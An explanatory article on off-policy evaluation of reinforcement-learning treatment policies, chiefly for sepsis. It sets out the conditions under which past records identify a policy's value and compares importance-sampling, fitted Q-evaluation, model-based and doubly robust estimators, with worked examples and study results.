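# Off-policy evaluation and clinical safety claims: what estimates from past records can and cannot show

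## Why are treatment policies judged from past records?

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods for estimating how well a decision rule would work, using data gathered while people followed a different rule. In medicine, the rule is a treatment policy, and the data are the records of patients whom clinicians treated in their usual way. The methods matter because researchers now derive treatment policies by computer, chiefly through reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions and their long-term effects. Producing such a policy is easier than finding out whether patients would do better under it. Researchers usually try to find out through off-policy evaluation first, and very often they use nothing else.

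### Sepsis as a sequence of decisions

Much of this research concerns sepsis, which is life-threatening organ dysfunction due to infection. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) calls sepsis a recurring benchmark because treatment is sequential, the stakes are high, and large collections of records exist. In *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the international treatment guideline, Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) estimate that there are about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year.

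In many patients with sepsis, blood pressure falls and the organs receive too little blood. Clinicians respond with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that raise blood pressure. Too much of either can cause harm. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of how clinicians use AI information in sepsis care, describes a later stage when clinicians may have to remove fluid they gave earlier because too much can injure the organs. A decision made on the first day can therefore change what treatment the patient needs on the third.

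The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) advise clinicians to give patients with poor circulation at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, and to add vasopressors if low blood pressure persists. The panel rated the certainty of the evidence as low for the fluid volume and very low for the sequence. If circulation is still poor after that initial volume, the panel accepts either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid. Trials have not settled which approach is better. The review *Sepsis* reports that two trials, CLOVERS and CLASSIC, found no significant difference in mortality between restrictive fluid strategies and the alternatives.

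Two similar patients may receive quite different care, depending on who is on duty and where. This variation is a problem for medicine, but it allows researchers to compare treatments using past records. They couldn't do so if every clinician treated such patients identically.

### From the bedside to a formula

Reinforcement learning needs the clinical problem in a fixed form. In a typical example, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) used data on 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, a research database of hospital records, and divided each stay into four-hour intervals. Each interval had 47 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details.

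The *state*, $s_t$, is the patient's recorded condition at a given interval. It summarizes the patient's *history*, $H_t$, which includes every measurement and treatment so far, though a clinician may draw on the whole history. The *action*, $a_t$, is the treatment chosen in that interval. Gottesman and colleagues sorted fluids into five levels, one for no treatment and four for the quartiles of the doses that physicians had given. They did the same for vasopressors, which makes 5 × 5 = 25 possible actions in each interval. The model leaves out all other treatments, including antibiotics.

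A *policy*, $\pi$, is a rule that maps the patient's recorded condition to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The *behaviour policy*, $\pi_b$, is the practice that produced the records. It is the combined habit of many clinicians, and nobody wrote it down, so researchers have to estimate it from what those clinicians did. The *target policy*, $\pi_e$, is the new rule whose effect they want to know. One patient's recorded sequence of conditions, treatments and outcomes is a *trajectory*.

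Next comes a score. The *reward*, $r_t$, says how good the result of a step was. In the sepsis example it is zero at every interval except the last, when survival earns a positive number and death a negative one. The *return* is the sum of a patient's rewards, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy's *value* is the average return that patients would have if their treatment followed it:

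$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $T$ is the patient's last interval, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ denotes the average over patients treated according to $\pi$.

Gottesman and colleagues score survival at +100 and death at −100, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.95$ and an average stay of 13 intervals. In their data 21% of patients died, so the average final score is 79 − 21 = 58. Discounting over 13 intervals multiplies this by about 0.51, which puts the value of the physicians' own policy near 30. If stays shrank to six intervals while mortality remained at 21%, the value would rise to about 43 even though no more patients survived. Because value depends on the reward and the discount factor, a reader who treats it as a survival rate will sometimes be wrong.

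Statisticians studied the same problem before these terms were in use. They call such a policy a dynamic treatment regime. *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2025) defines this as a sequence of decision rules that tailor treatment to a patient's changing status. The conditions below come largely from this statistical research.

### Why researchers do not simply try the policy

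If a hospital could run a new treatment policy on many patients, researchers could evaluate it by averaging the returns. Reinforcement learning in games and robotics works roughly this way, with a program that tries actions, including bad ones, and keeps what succeeds. In a hospital, bad actions could harm patients. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, regard that risk as unjustifiable outside a formal trial. Researchers therefore use *offline* reinforcement learning, which derives a policy from a fixed set of records without new experiments.

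This caution is justified because learned policies can be wrong in ways that nobody intended. In one experiment, Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy that could decide only when to intubate a patient (insert a breathing tube). It recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did. The researchers found that the policy was identifying patients who needed additional care of some kind, but intubation was the only care it could assign. A ward that adopted this policy would have intubated patients who needed other treatment. When the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to the available treatments, the excess recommendations disappeared.

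A randomised trial is the accepted way to test a treatment on patients, but it is slow and expensive and compares only a few alternatives at a time. Learning algorithms can produce dozens of candidate policies. Gottesman and colleagues produced 50 sepsis policies in a single analysis, one for each random division of their data. Researchers use past records to decide which candidates, if any, deserve a trial because those records are already available.

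In practice, most studies evaluate treatment policies only on past records. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare, published between 2016 and 2026, as background to a simulation of how data preparation affects such policies. Forty-five relied solely on retrospective evaluation, which uses historical data. Two used a simulated environment, and three tested their models on new patients in a prospective trial.

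Those three trials concerned blood glucose in type 2 diabetes, electrical stimulation of the brain in Parkinson's disease, and incontinence after prostate surgery. One is described in its title as a proof of concept and another as a pilot. None tested a sepsis policy, although Frost and colleagues cite a dozen sepsis studies that use four-hour steps. Both simulator studies dealt with blood glucose, a field that is unusual in having a simulator, of patients with type 1 diabetes, that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved as a substitute for animal testing. The count covers only policies learned from health records, not every use of reinforcement learning in health. Zhao notes that studies of mobile-health apps randomise more often, though they frequently measure a short-term change in behaviour rather than a lasting health outcome. For treatments given in hospital, the retrospective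 estimate is generally the only evidence available.

### Three conditions for an answer from records

Off-policy evaluation aims to estimate $V^{\pi_e}$ from trajectories recorded under $\pi_b$. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) stress in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that this quantity is counterfactual, because it concerns what would have happened to patients under treatment that many of them did not get. Some methods reweight the recorded returns, and others predict the missing outcomes with a model. Before choosing a method, an evaluator needs to ask whether the records determine $V^{\pi_e}$ at all. They do so under three conditions.

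Let $Y(\bar a)$ be the return a patient would have had under the treatment sequence $\bar a$, whether or not clinicians gave that sequence. Let $\bar A$ be the sequence they gave and $Y$ the recorded return.

*Consistency* means that the treatment on record is the treatment the policy means, so that a patient who received the sequence $\bar a$ shows the outcome that belongs to $\bar a$:

$$Y = Y(\bar a) \quad \text{if } \bar A = \bar a$$

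The same must hold for the patient's condition at each step. This assumption is nearly a truism, but it can fail because of how hospitals keep records and how researchers code them. Zhao points out that an entry may record that a drug was ordered, not that it was given. Coding doses into levels can also group different treatments together. In the data of Gottesman and colleagues, a few patients received far larger doses than the rest, so the top level covers a wide range of amounts. A policy that recommends "the top level of vasopressor" could therefore mean many different doses, and the outcomes recorded at that level come from a mixture of them. Wang and Tom add the assumption that one patient's treatment does not affect another patient's outcome, which they note may not hold for vaccination against an infectious disease.

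The next condition is that the records contain every common cause of treatment and outcome. Among patients with the same recorded history, the choice of treatment must carry no further information about how they would fare:

$$A_t \perp \{Y(\bar a) \text{ for all } \bar a\} \mid H_t \quad \text{for every } t$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of", and the full condition also covers the patient's later states and rewards under each possible sequence. Authors call it sequential ignorability, sequential randomisation or the absence of unmeasured confounders. A trial that assigns each treatment at random satisfies it by design. A target policy that uses only recorded information satisfies it too, so any violation comes from how the original clinicians made their decisions. Namkoong and colleagues judge that the condition is almost always violated where the behaviour policy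 is unknown, because clinicians act on what they see at the bedside and hear from the patient, and little of this is recorded in coded form. No calculation on the data can confirm that the condition holds, so Gottesman and colleagues conclude that people who know the disease have to argue for it.

*Overlap* requires that clinicians sometimes gave, to patients with the same history, every treatment that the target policy might choose:

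$$\pi_b(a \mid h) > 0 \quad \text{whenever } \pi_e(a \mid h) > 0$$

Wang and Tom use a stronger version, in which every admissible treatment has some chance of being chosen after every possible history. They need it because they are searching for the best policy among all possible ones. The weaker version is enough to evaluate a single policy. For example, if the target policy never gives high-dose vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure, evaluating it does not require records of clinicians doing so.

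The records determine the target policy's value only when all three conditions hold, and larger samples then improve the estimate. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) treats missing overlap as a gap in what the data can identify, and replaces the single estimate with a range whose width depends on how smoothly the researcher assumes outcomes vary. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) shows that, similarly, when a common cause is unrecorded, the data may no longer determine a single expected outcome for a treatment rule. Ten times as many patients would not solve either problem, because the larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

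Some of the conditions are also easier to check than others. An analyst can search the records for patients who received the recommended treatment and ask a ward how it documents a dose, but neither check would reveal a cause that was never recorded.

### Four claims that papers run together

Even when the conditions hold and the estimate is favorable, it may be unclear what the study has established, because published work tends to conflate four claims that need different evidence.

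The most modest claim is that one candidate policy has a higher value than another, $V^{\pi_1} > V^{\pi_2}$. This ranking can be right even when both estimates are wrong, provided the errors have the same direction and similar size. A ranking is enough to discard weak candidates, but it does not show that the top-ranked policy is good, since the best of 50 learned policies may still be worse than ordinary care.

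The claim that the policy achieves a higher average return than clinicians, $V^{\pi_e} > V^{\pi_b}$, compares two estimates that are not equally reliable. The clinicians' value can be estimated without counterfactual reasoning by averaging their patients' recorded returns, which is why Gottesman and colleagues could estimate it with high confidence. The policy's value depends on all three conditions, and any error in it directly affects the comparison because no similar error in the clinicians' value offsets it. The claim also depends on the choice of reward. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) warn that a reward for meeting blood-pressure targets alone could lead to excessive vasopressor doses and long-term harm. Such a policy could score higher than clinicians on that reward even though patients did worse.

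An average cannot establish that a policy harms few patients, because that is a claim about individuals. If 210 of 1,000 patients die under usual care, a new policy could save 60 of those 210 but kill 30 others who would have lived. Deaths would fall to 180, and the average undiscounted return, with +100 for survival and −100 for death, would rise from 58 to 64 despite those 30 deaths. An analyst could not identify the 30 from the records, because each patient appears there under only one course of treatment. Analysts can estimate averages within groups, by age or kidney function for instance, to see whether some group fares worse. Zhao recommends such checks because a good average can hide harm to smaller groups. They work only for groups that the records identify and that contain enough patients.

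Whether a policy is ready for use on patients depends on everything above and on facts about the ward that past records do not contain. Clinicians may accept, change, delay or ignore a recommendation, so the treatment patients receive depends on both the policy and its users, and Zhao argues that the two should be evaluated together. A policy may also fail at another hospital, or at the same hospital a year later if standards of care have changed.

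The AI Clinician is a sepsis treatment policy learned from intensive-care records. When critics questioned its safety, its developers replied that they had evaluated it only retrospectively and that it was "nowhere near ready as a medical device" (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*).

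## How is a new policy's value estimated from old treatment decisions?

Researchers can estimate a new sepsis policy's value from old records in two ways. They can give more weight to the outcomes of patients whose clinicians treated them as the policy would have, or they can learn from the records how patients respond to treatment and then predict outcomes under the policy. Common estimators use one of these approaches or combine them.

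An estimator is *unbiased* if its average over many hypothetical repetitions of the data equals the true value, and *consistent* if it approaches the true value as the number of patients grows. Neither property guarantees an accurate estimate from one data set. An unbiased estimator can have high variance, meaning its results scatter widely, so the estimate from a single study may be far from the true value.

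### Reweighting the recorded outcomes

Importance sampling is an old technique for estimating an average under one distribution from samples drawn under another. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, worked out several versions for reinforcement learning. They all start from the probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$ under a policy $\pi$:

$$p_\pi(\tau)=p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(r_t,s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

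The terms $p(\cdot)$ describe the patient's starting condition and the body's response to treatment. They are the same whoever chose the treatment, so they cancel when one divides the trajectory's probability under the target policy by its probability under the behaviour policy. What remains for patient $i$ is the *importance weight*:

$$W_i=\prod_{t=0}^{T}\frac{\pi_e(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_b(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}$$

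This cancellation is the method's great attraction, because nobody has to model the disease. The *ordinary importance sampling* estimator multiplies each patient's return $G_i$ by the weight and averages over all $n$ patients:

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}W_i\,G_i$$

Suppose 100 similar patients each face one decision. Clinicians give drug B with probability 0.1, and the target policy always gives B. The return is 1 for survival and 0 for death, so the value is a survival rate. Each patient who received B has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, and everyone else has a weight of 0. If 10 patients received B and 8 of them survived, the estimate is 10 × 8 / 100 = 0.80, which is also the survival rate among those ten.

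By chance, however, clinicians might have given B to only 8 of the 100 patients. If 7 of those survived, the ordinary estimate is 10 × 7 / 100 = 0.70, although 87.5% of the patients on B lived. The estimate is low because fewer patients than expected received B. If 12 had received B and 11 had survived, the estimated survival rate would be 1.10.

*Weighted importance sampling* (WIS) avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

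$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{W_1G_1+W_2G_2+\dots+W_nG_n}{W_1+W_2+\dots+W_n}$$

With 10 patients on B, the weighted estimate is 80/100 = 0.80, as before. With 8 on B, it is 70/80 = 0.875. The weighted estimate can never fall outside the range of the recorded returns. If the true survival rate on B is 0.80, the standard deviation across repeated samples of 100 patients is about 0.27 for the ordinary estimate and about 0.13 for the weighted one.

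Weighted importance sampling (WIS) introduces some bias. With a single patient, the weight cancels and WIS returns that patient's outcome whatever the target policy is. The estimate therefore starts near the value of the clinicians' policy and moves towards the target policy's value as patients accumulate. Precup and colleagues describe WIS as consistent but biased, and as often faster and more stable in practice than ordinary importance sampling, which is consistent and unbiased.

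They also introduced a *per-decision* version. A reward on the first day cannot depend on a treatment chosen on the third, so it needs a weight only for the decisions made up to that point:

$$\hat V_{\text{PDIS}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,W_i^{(t)}\,r_{i,t}$$

Here $W_i^{(t)}$ is the product of patient $i$'s probability ratios from the first decision up to the one at time $t$. The per-decision estimator remains unbiased and removes some needless variation. It helps in problems such as glucose control, where each day can have its own reward. When the only reward is survival at the end of the stay, it gives the same result as ordinary importance sampling, because every decision precedes that reward. A weighted per-decision version is again consistent but biased.

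All these estimators require the behaviour policy's probabilities, and their main error is variance. The weight is a product with one factor per decision, and Jiang and Li (2015) note in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that the variance easily grows exponentially with the number of decisions. In the sepsis records of Gottesman and colleagues, every policy's value must lie between −100 and 100, but the unweighted estimates fell outside that range by many orders of magnitude. The weighted estimates were at least plausible, but the erratic unweighted results are a reason for caution about them too, because both depend on the same few heavily weighted patients.

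Jiang and Li point out that the estimate stays unbiased only if the target policy does not depend on the patients used to evaluate it. A policy learned from a set of records tends to favour the treatments that happened to go well for those patients. Researchers therefore learn the policy from one group of patients and evaluate it on another.

### Predicting outcomes by repeated regression

*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) estimates the target policy's *Q-function*, $Q(s,a)$, which is the expected return after giving treatment $a$ in condition $s$ and following the policy from then on. It needs no importance weights. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) proposed it in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* to check whether a learned policy satisfied limits on cost or risk.

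The method cuts the records into single steps. Each step $j$ has a condition $s_j$, a treatment $a_j$, a reward $r_j$ and a next condition $s'_j$. Beginning with an arbitrary function $Q_0$, the analyst repeats one regression $K$ times:

$$Q_k=\arg\min_{f\in F}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(f(s_j,a_j)-\big[r_j+\gamma\sum_{a}\pi_e(a\mid s'_j)\,Q_{k-1}(s'_j,a)\big]\Big)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of steps and $F$ is the set of functions that the regression can fit, such as neural networks of a certain size. The regression is fitted to the quantity in square brackets, which is the recorded reward plus the previous round's prediction for what follows. That prediction uses the treatment the target policy would choose next, not the one the clinician chose. After the last round, the analyst averages the predictions for the patients' starting conditions.

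A second decision makes the drug B example long enough to show this. After the first treatment, each of the 100 patients is either stable or unstable. Clinicians then give drug C with probability 0.5, whatever the condition, while the target policy always gives C. Suppose the records contain the following:

- 40 patients are stable at the second decision. Of these, 20 receive C and 18 of the 20 survive.
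- 60 patients are unstable. Of these, 30 receive C and 18 of the 30 survive.
- Of the 10 patients who received B at first, 6 are stable and 4 unstable. Three of the stable ones and one of the unstable ones then receive C, and all four survive.

The first regression, for the second decision, predicts survival after C at 18/20 = 0.90 for stable patients and 18/30 = 0.60 for unstable ones. The next regression, for the first decision, replaces each patient's outcome with the prediction for the condition the patient reached. Of the ten patients given B, six became stable and four became unstable, so the estimated value of giving B and then C is (6 × 0.90 + 4 × 0.60) / 10 = 0.78.

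Only four patients in the data received both drugs, but FQE uses data from all 50 patients who received C, including those who had a different drug first. This requires the assumption that a stable patient who had B will respond to C like any other stable patient. If B has a lingering effect that the recorded condition does not capture, the assumption is false and the estimate is biased, no matter how many patients the data include.

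Le and colleagues proved a bound that separates the sources of error. With high probability, given enough data,

$$\left|V^{\pi_e}-\hat V_{\text{FQE}}\right|\le\frac{\gamma^{1/2}}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}\left(\sqrt{\beta}\,(2d+\varepsilon)+\frac{2\gamma^{K/2}\,C}{(1-\gamma)^{1/2}}\right)$$

The last term, in which $C$ is the largest possible cost or reward of a step, shrinks as the number of rounds $K$ grows. The term $\varepsilon$ shrinks with more data, but $d$ does not, because it measures how badly the best function in $F$ fits the regression targets in the worst case. The coefficient $\beta$ measures coverage and is large when a policy could lead patients into combinations of condition and treatment that are rare in the records.

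At a discount factor of 0.95, the fraction in front is about 87, so even a small misfit can allow a large error in the value. Le and colleagues say that the misfit cannot be estimated in general, and they assume it is zero when they derive the guarantee for their complete algorithm. FQE is therefore consistent only if the regression can represent the true function and the records cover the policy's treatments. Without that coverage, FQE depends on extrapolation, which causes other problems.

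### Simulating patients with a learned model

Another way to predict outcomes is to build a model of the patient and simulate the policy on it. The analyst estimates $\hat p(s'\mid s,a)$, the probability of each next condition given the current condition and treatment, and $\hat r(s,a)$, the expected reward. The policy's estimated value is the average return across many simulated patients.

In the two-drug example, a model based on simple counts would estimate a 60% chance of becoming stable after B, then survival rates after C of 0.90 for patients who became stable and 0.60 for those who did not. This gives 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.78, the same as FQE. The two methods give different estimates when there are too many conditions to count outcomes for each one, and both have to generalise from similar cases. FQE then has to predict only the expected return, whereas the model has to predict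 the patient's whole next condition, and any error carries into the next simulated step.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, built a patient model of this kind for insulin dosing. They had records of 12,981 hospital patients over 119,941 treatment days, and they trained the dosing policy by letting it interact with the model. The model's glucose predictions had an average error of 2.13 mmol/L in the internal test set and 2.28 in an external one, and their correlation with measured values was about 0.7 in both. These errors are about a third of the width of the study's target glucose range, 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L. They also evaluated the policy with WIS, which does not depend on the patient model's predictions.

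Glucose measurements arrive several times a day, so researchers can check such a model closely. Sepsis models are harder to check, and Gottesman and colleagues found that theirs was strongly optimistic. With their reward and average length of stay, a value of about 50 would mean that no patient dies. The model-based estimates reached 70, which would also require patients to leave intensive care in roughly half the usual time. These estimates varied much less between random divisions of the data than the weighted ones did, so an analyst who judged the methods by consistency would have trusted the wrong one.

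Like FQE, a learned model gives a consistent estimate only if its form is correct and the data cover what the policy does. Jiang and Li regard this as the basic weakness of regression methods, because the bias is hard to quantify from the data and one cannot tell how far to trust the estimates.

### Correcting the predictions with real outcomes

*Doubly robust* estimators begin with a prediction and use importance weights to correct it wherever the records show what really happened. Jiang and Li extended the idea from single decisions to sequences. Their estimator works backwards through each patient's trajectory, starting from zero after the last step:

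$$\hat V^{\text{DR}}_{t}=\hat V(s_t)+\lambda_t\Big(r_t+\gamma\,\hat V^{\text{DR}}_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

Here $\lambda_t$ is the target policy's probability of giving the recorded treatment at time $t$, divided by the behaviour policy's probability of giving it. The functions $\hat Q$ and $\hat V$ are predictions from FQE or a patient model. $\hat V(s)$ is the average of $\hat Q(s,a)$ over the treatments the target policy would choose. The term in brackets is the difference between what followed and what the model predicted. If the predictions are always zero, the formula reduces to per-decision importance sampling.

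In the example, the starting prediction is 0.78 for everyone. The corrections for the first decision add up to zero because 0.78 is the average of the values that the ten patients on B later reached. For the second decision, the model predicted 3 × 0.90 + 0.60 = 3.3 survivors among the four patients who received both drugs. All four survived, which is 0.7 more than predicted. Each of those patients has a weight of 10 × 2 = 20, so the correction is 20 × 0.7 / 100 = 0.14 and the estimate rises to 0.92.

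Thomas and Brunskill (2016) proposed a *weighted doubly robust* estimator in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. Like WIS, it divides by the sum of the weights at each step. Here that sum is 80, so the correction becomes 20 × 0.7 / 80 = 0.175. The table shows each method's result for these 100 patients, and what it would be if the one unstable patient who received both drugs had died.

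| Estimator | All four survive | The unstable patient dies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary importance sampling | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| FQE, or a model based on counts | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Doubly robust | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 0.96 | 0.70 |

A single death raises the weighted estimate of mortality from 0% to 25%, while the FQE estimate barely changes. FQE's stability is useful only if its prediction model is sound, and the table doesn't show whether it is.

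The estimate is called "doubly robust" because it can be right if either the behaviour policy's probabilities or the model is correct. The corrections remove the model's bias when the probabilities are correct, and they average out to zero when the model is correct, even if the weights are wrong. For the estimate to be strictly unbiased, the predictions must also be fitted on different patients from those used for the corrections, which the small example doesn't do, for simplicity. Jiang and Li suggest splitting the patients into groups, fitting the predictions on all but one group, correcting them on the remaining group, and rotating so that every patient contributes to the average.

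Even with perfect predictions, the estimate has some variance, because patients in the same condition who receive the same treatment have different outcomes, and the weights magnify those differences. Jiang and Li proved that when the analyst assumes almost nothing about the disease, no unbiased estimator can have a lower variance than theirs has with perfect predictions.

The correction can also make a good prediction worse. Thomas and Brunskill built two small artificial problems, one where the correction helps and one where it hurts. In the first, the model could not represent the process correctly, so its error stopped falling however much data it had, while the error of the weighted doubly robust estimator kept shrinking. In the second, the model quickly became accurate, and the correction only added noise. They proposed an estimator called MAGIC, which uses importance weights for the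 early part of a trajectory and the model for the rest. It combines the estimates from several switching points to minimise the estimated error. MAGIC did well in their simulations, where the behaviour policy was known exactly.

Using sepsis records, Gottesman and colleagues found that their model's optimistic bias carried over into the weighted doubly robust estimates, which made the learned policy appear to do better than physicians. With weighted per-decision importance sampling, which uses no model, the estimates varied more and the apparent advantage disappeared.

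### The clinicians' probabilities are estimates too

In the drug B example, the clinicians' probability of 0.1 was given. In practice, an analyst estimates $\pi_b(a\mid s)$ by predicting which treatment a clinician would give to a patient in a particular condition. Any error in this estimate affects the weight, because the estimate is in its denominator.

The model's probabilities must be *calibrated*. Among patients to whom it assigns a 10% chance of receiving drug B, about 10% should have received it. A model can predict the most likely treatment correctly and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose clinicians choose drug A 90% of the time and the model estimates 99%. It correctly predicts that A is more likely for every patient, but those who received B now have a weight of 100 instead of 10.

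Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, measured how errors in the estimated probabilities affect the WIS estimate. They first used a simulated task with known probabilities, in which an agent moves around a map for 15 steps, with five possible actions at each step. An average error of as little as 0.06 in the estimated probabilities could shift the WIS estimate by more than 50%. In the drug B example, if the analyst estimates 0.16 instead of 0.10, the weight falls from 10 to 6.25 and the ordinary estimate from 0.80 to 0.50. The WIS estimate would not change, because every patient on B has the same wrong weight and the error cancels. Errors that differ from patient to patient do not cancel, and they multiply over a long stay. If each factor is 20% too large, the weight after 13 decisions is about 11 times too large.

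The researchers then used real sepsis records with 25 possible treatments to compare each model's predicted probabilities with the treatments given to physiologically similar patients in a separate test set. They measured the difference by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For the least ill patients, the distance was 0.213 for a neural network and 0.129 for approximate nearest neighbours, a simple method that copies the choices made for the most similar patients. For the most severely ill, the distances were 0.426 and 0.199. The test set comparison also used nearest neighbours, which may favour the simple method. Even so, the neural network did much worse for the sickest patients, for whom there were fewer records to learn from.

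To test whether this affected the value estimates, Raghu and colleagues needed a target policy with a known value. They divided the patients into two sets, treated the clinicians' practice in one set as the target policy, and estimated its value from the other set. They could then check the estimate against the returns of the patients treated under the target policy. With a random division, weighted importance sampling had a mean squared error of 2.48 using nearest neighbours and 4.04 using the neural network. When they divided the patients so that the two practices differed more, the errors were 2.04 and 4.65.

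The choice of method hardly mattered for the weighted doubly robust estimator, because the prediction model dominated the result. Under the random division, the estimator's error was about 2.0 with either method, compared with 0.177 for the prediction model alone, so the doubly robust correction made the estimate worse. When the practices differed more, the estimator and the model alone both had errors of about 3.9, so the correction made no difference.

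*Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2018) found that estimating the behaviour policy from the same data used for the evaluation often gives a lower error than using the true policy, because it corrects for chance variation in which treatments patients received. In the drug B example with 8 patients on B, the observed frequency is 0.08 and the weight is 12.5. Ordinary importance sampling then gives 12.5 × 7 / 100 = 0.875, the same as the weighted version. The two match exactly because the 100 patients are alike. When every patient is different, the analyst has to decide which patients count as similar, and the calibration problem returns.

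### How the estimators compare in tests

Testing an estimation method fairly requires knowing the target policy's true value, so most comparisons use simulated problems. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2021) is the broadest early comparison. It tested 33 methods in eight artificial environments, including simple graphs, grids, a car that has to climb a hill and an Atari driving game. It found each target policy's true value by running the policy 10,000 times, and repeated every experiment ten times.

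No method was consistently the best. The leader, MAGIC combined with FQE, came within 10% of the best result for that condition in only 30.0% of experimental conditions, and FQE alone did so in 23.7%. Weighted versions of importance sampling tended to be more accurate than unweighted ones. Learned models of the environment did well in small problems with plenty of data and poorly in complex ones. In the driving game, which has very long sequences and complex visual input, none of the methods based purely on prediction convincingly beat a naive average of the recorded returns, which ignores the target policy.

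Some of their results bear directly on medicine. Doubly robust methods could do worse than plain prediction when the behaviour policy had to be estimated, especially with little data. The difference between the old and new policies also affected accuracy at least as much as the number of decisions did. When the researchers started from a short problem with similar policies, lengthening the sequences reduced accuracy by a factor of 10, and a comparable increase in the difference between the policies reduced it by a factor of 100.

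Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether these estimators can pick the best of many candidate policies. They used a sepsis simulator with 1,440 patient conditions, defined by diabetes status and four vital signs, and eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation. Survival earned +1 and death −1. In each of ten runs, they trained 96 policies on 10,000 simulated patients and evaluated them on another 10,000. They compared the estimated and true rankings of the policies by rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings match and around 0 when they are unrelated.

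FQE's estimates correlated with the truth at 0.89, WIS's at 0.74, the learned patient model's at 0.66 and the weighted doubly robust estimator's at 0.64. The values that the learning algorithm had assigned to its own policies correlated at less than 0.3. This kind of algorithm always picks the treatment with the highest estimated value, so it also picks treatments whose values it has overestimated, and those values are then used as its expected performance. FQE instead evaluates a policy that is already fixed and, in this design, uses different patients.

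Because FQE requires a new series of regressions for every candidate, Tang and Wiens also tried using WIS to narrow the 96 policies to 24 before applying FQE. The selected policies were at least as good as those chosen by FQE alone. However, the simulation's conditions favored all the methods. Treatments in the main experiment were random, so every option occurred in every kind of patient, and no measurements were missing or noisy. When the simulated clinicians followed a nearly optimal policy with 10% random choices, selection became slightly worse. Real clinicians are closer to this second case, and FQE might not reach 0.89 on their records.

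These comparisons date from 2021, and researchers have since put much effort into *marginalized* importance weighting. This method estimates how much more often each combination of condition and treatment would occur under the target policy than in the records. It avoids multiplying a ratio for every decision, but the new ratio must itself be learned. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a way of correcting such learned weights on D4RL, a standard collection of non-clinical data sets. The correction reduced the error in 11 of 12 combinations of data set and policy.

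The correction reduced error on average, but its effect varied with the effective sample size, which matters for hospital data. The error fell by 80.8% where the effective sample size was high, meaning that the weighted estimate rested on a large share of the data, and it rose by 16.8% where the effective sample size was low. The correction also more than doubled the error of the weighting method that had been the most accurate of the four, from 0.465 to 1.03. That method's value estimates got worse even though its weights improved by the paper's measure of calibration.

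### Ranking policies and getting the value right

Most of the accuracy figures from Voloshin and colleagues measure the size of the error in a policy's estimated value. They are not interchangeable with the results from Tang and Wiens, who measured whether the policies were ranked correctly. Tang and Wiens deliberately did not report the mean squared error, because choosing among candidates requires only the ranking.

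In the simulated sepsis data, both methods ranked policies fairly well but could badly misjudge their values. The learned patient model gave almost every policy a value close to 0, which before discounting would mean that about half the patients die. It consistently underestimated the policies' values, but its rank correlation was 0.66. The WIS estimates separated good policies from bad ones fairly well, but for policies whose true value was above 0, they covered almost the whole range from −1 to 1. A researcher who read any one of them as a forecast of survival could have been wrong by nearly the width of the scale.

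An estimator can rank policies correctly and still be wrong about whether each one improves on ordinary care. Suppose three policies have true survival rates of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, and an estimator puts them at 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. The rank correlation between the estimates and the true rates is 1. But if the survival rate under ordinary care is 0.82, the estimates make all three policies look better than ordinary care when they are actually worse.

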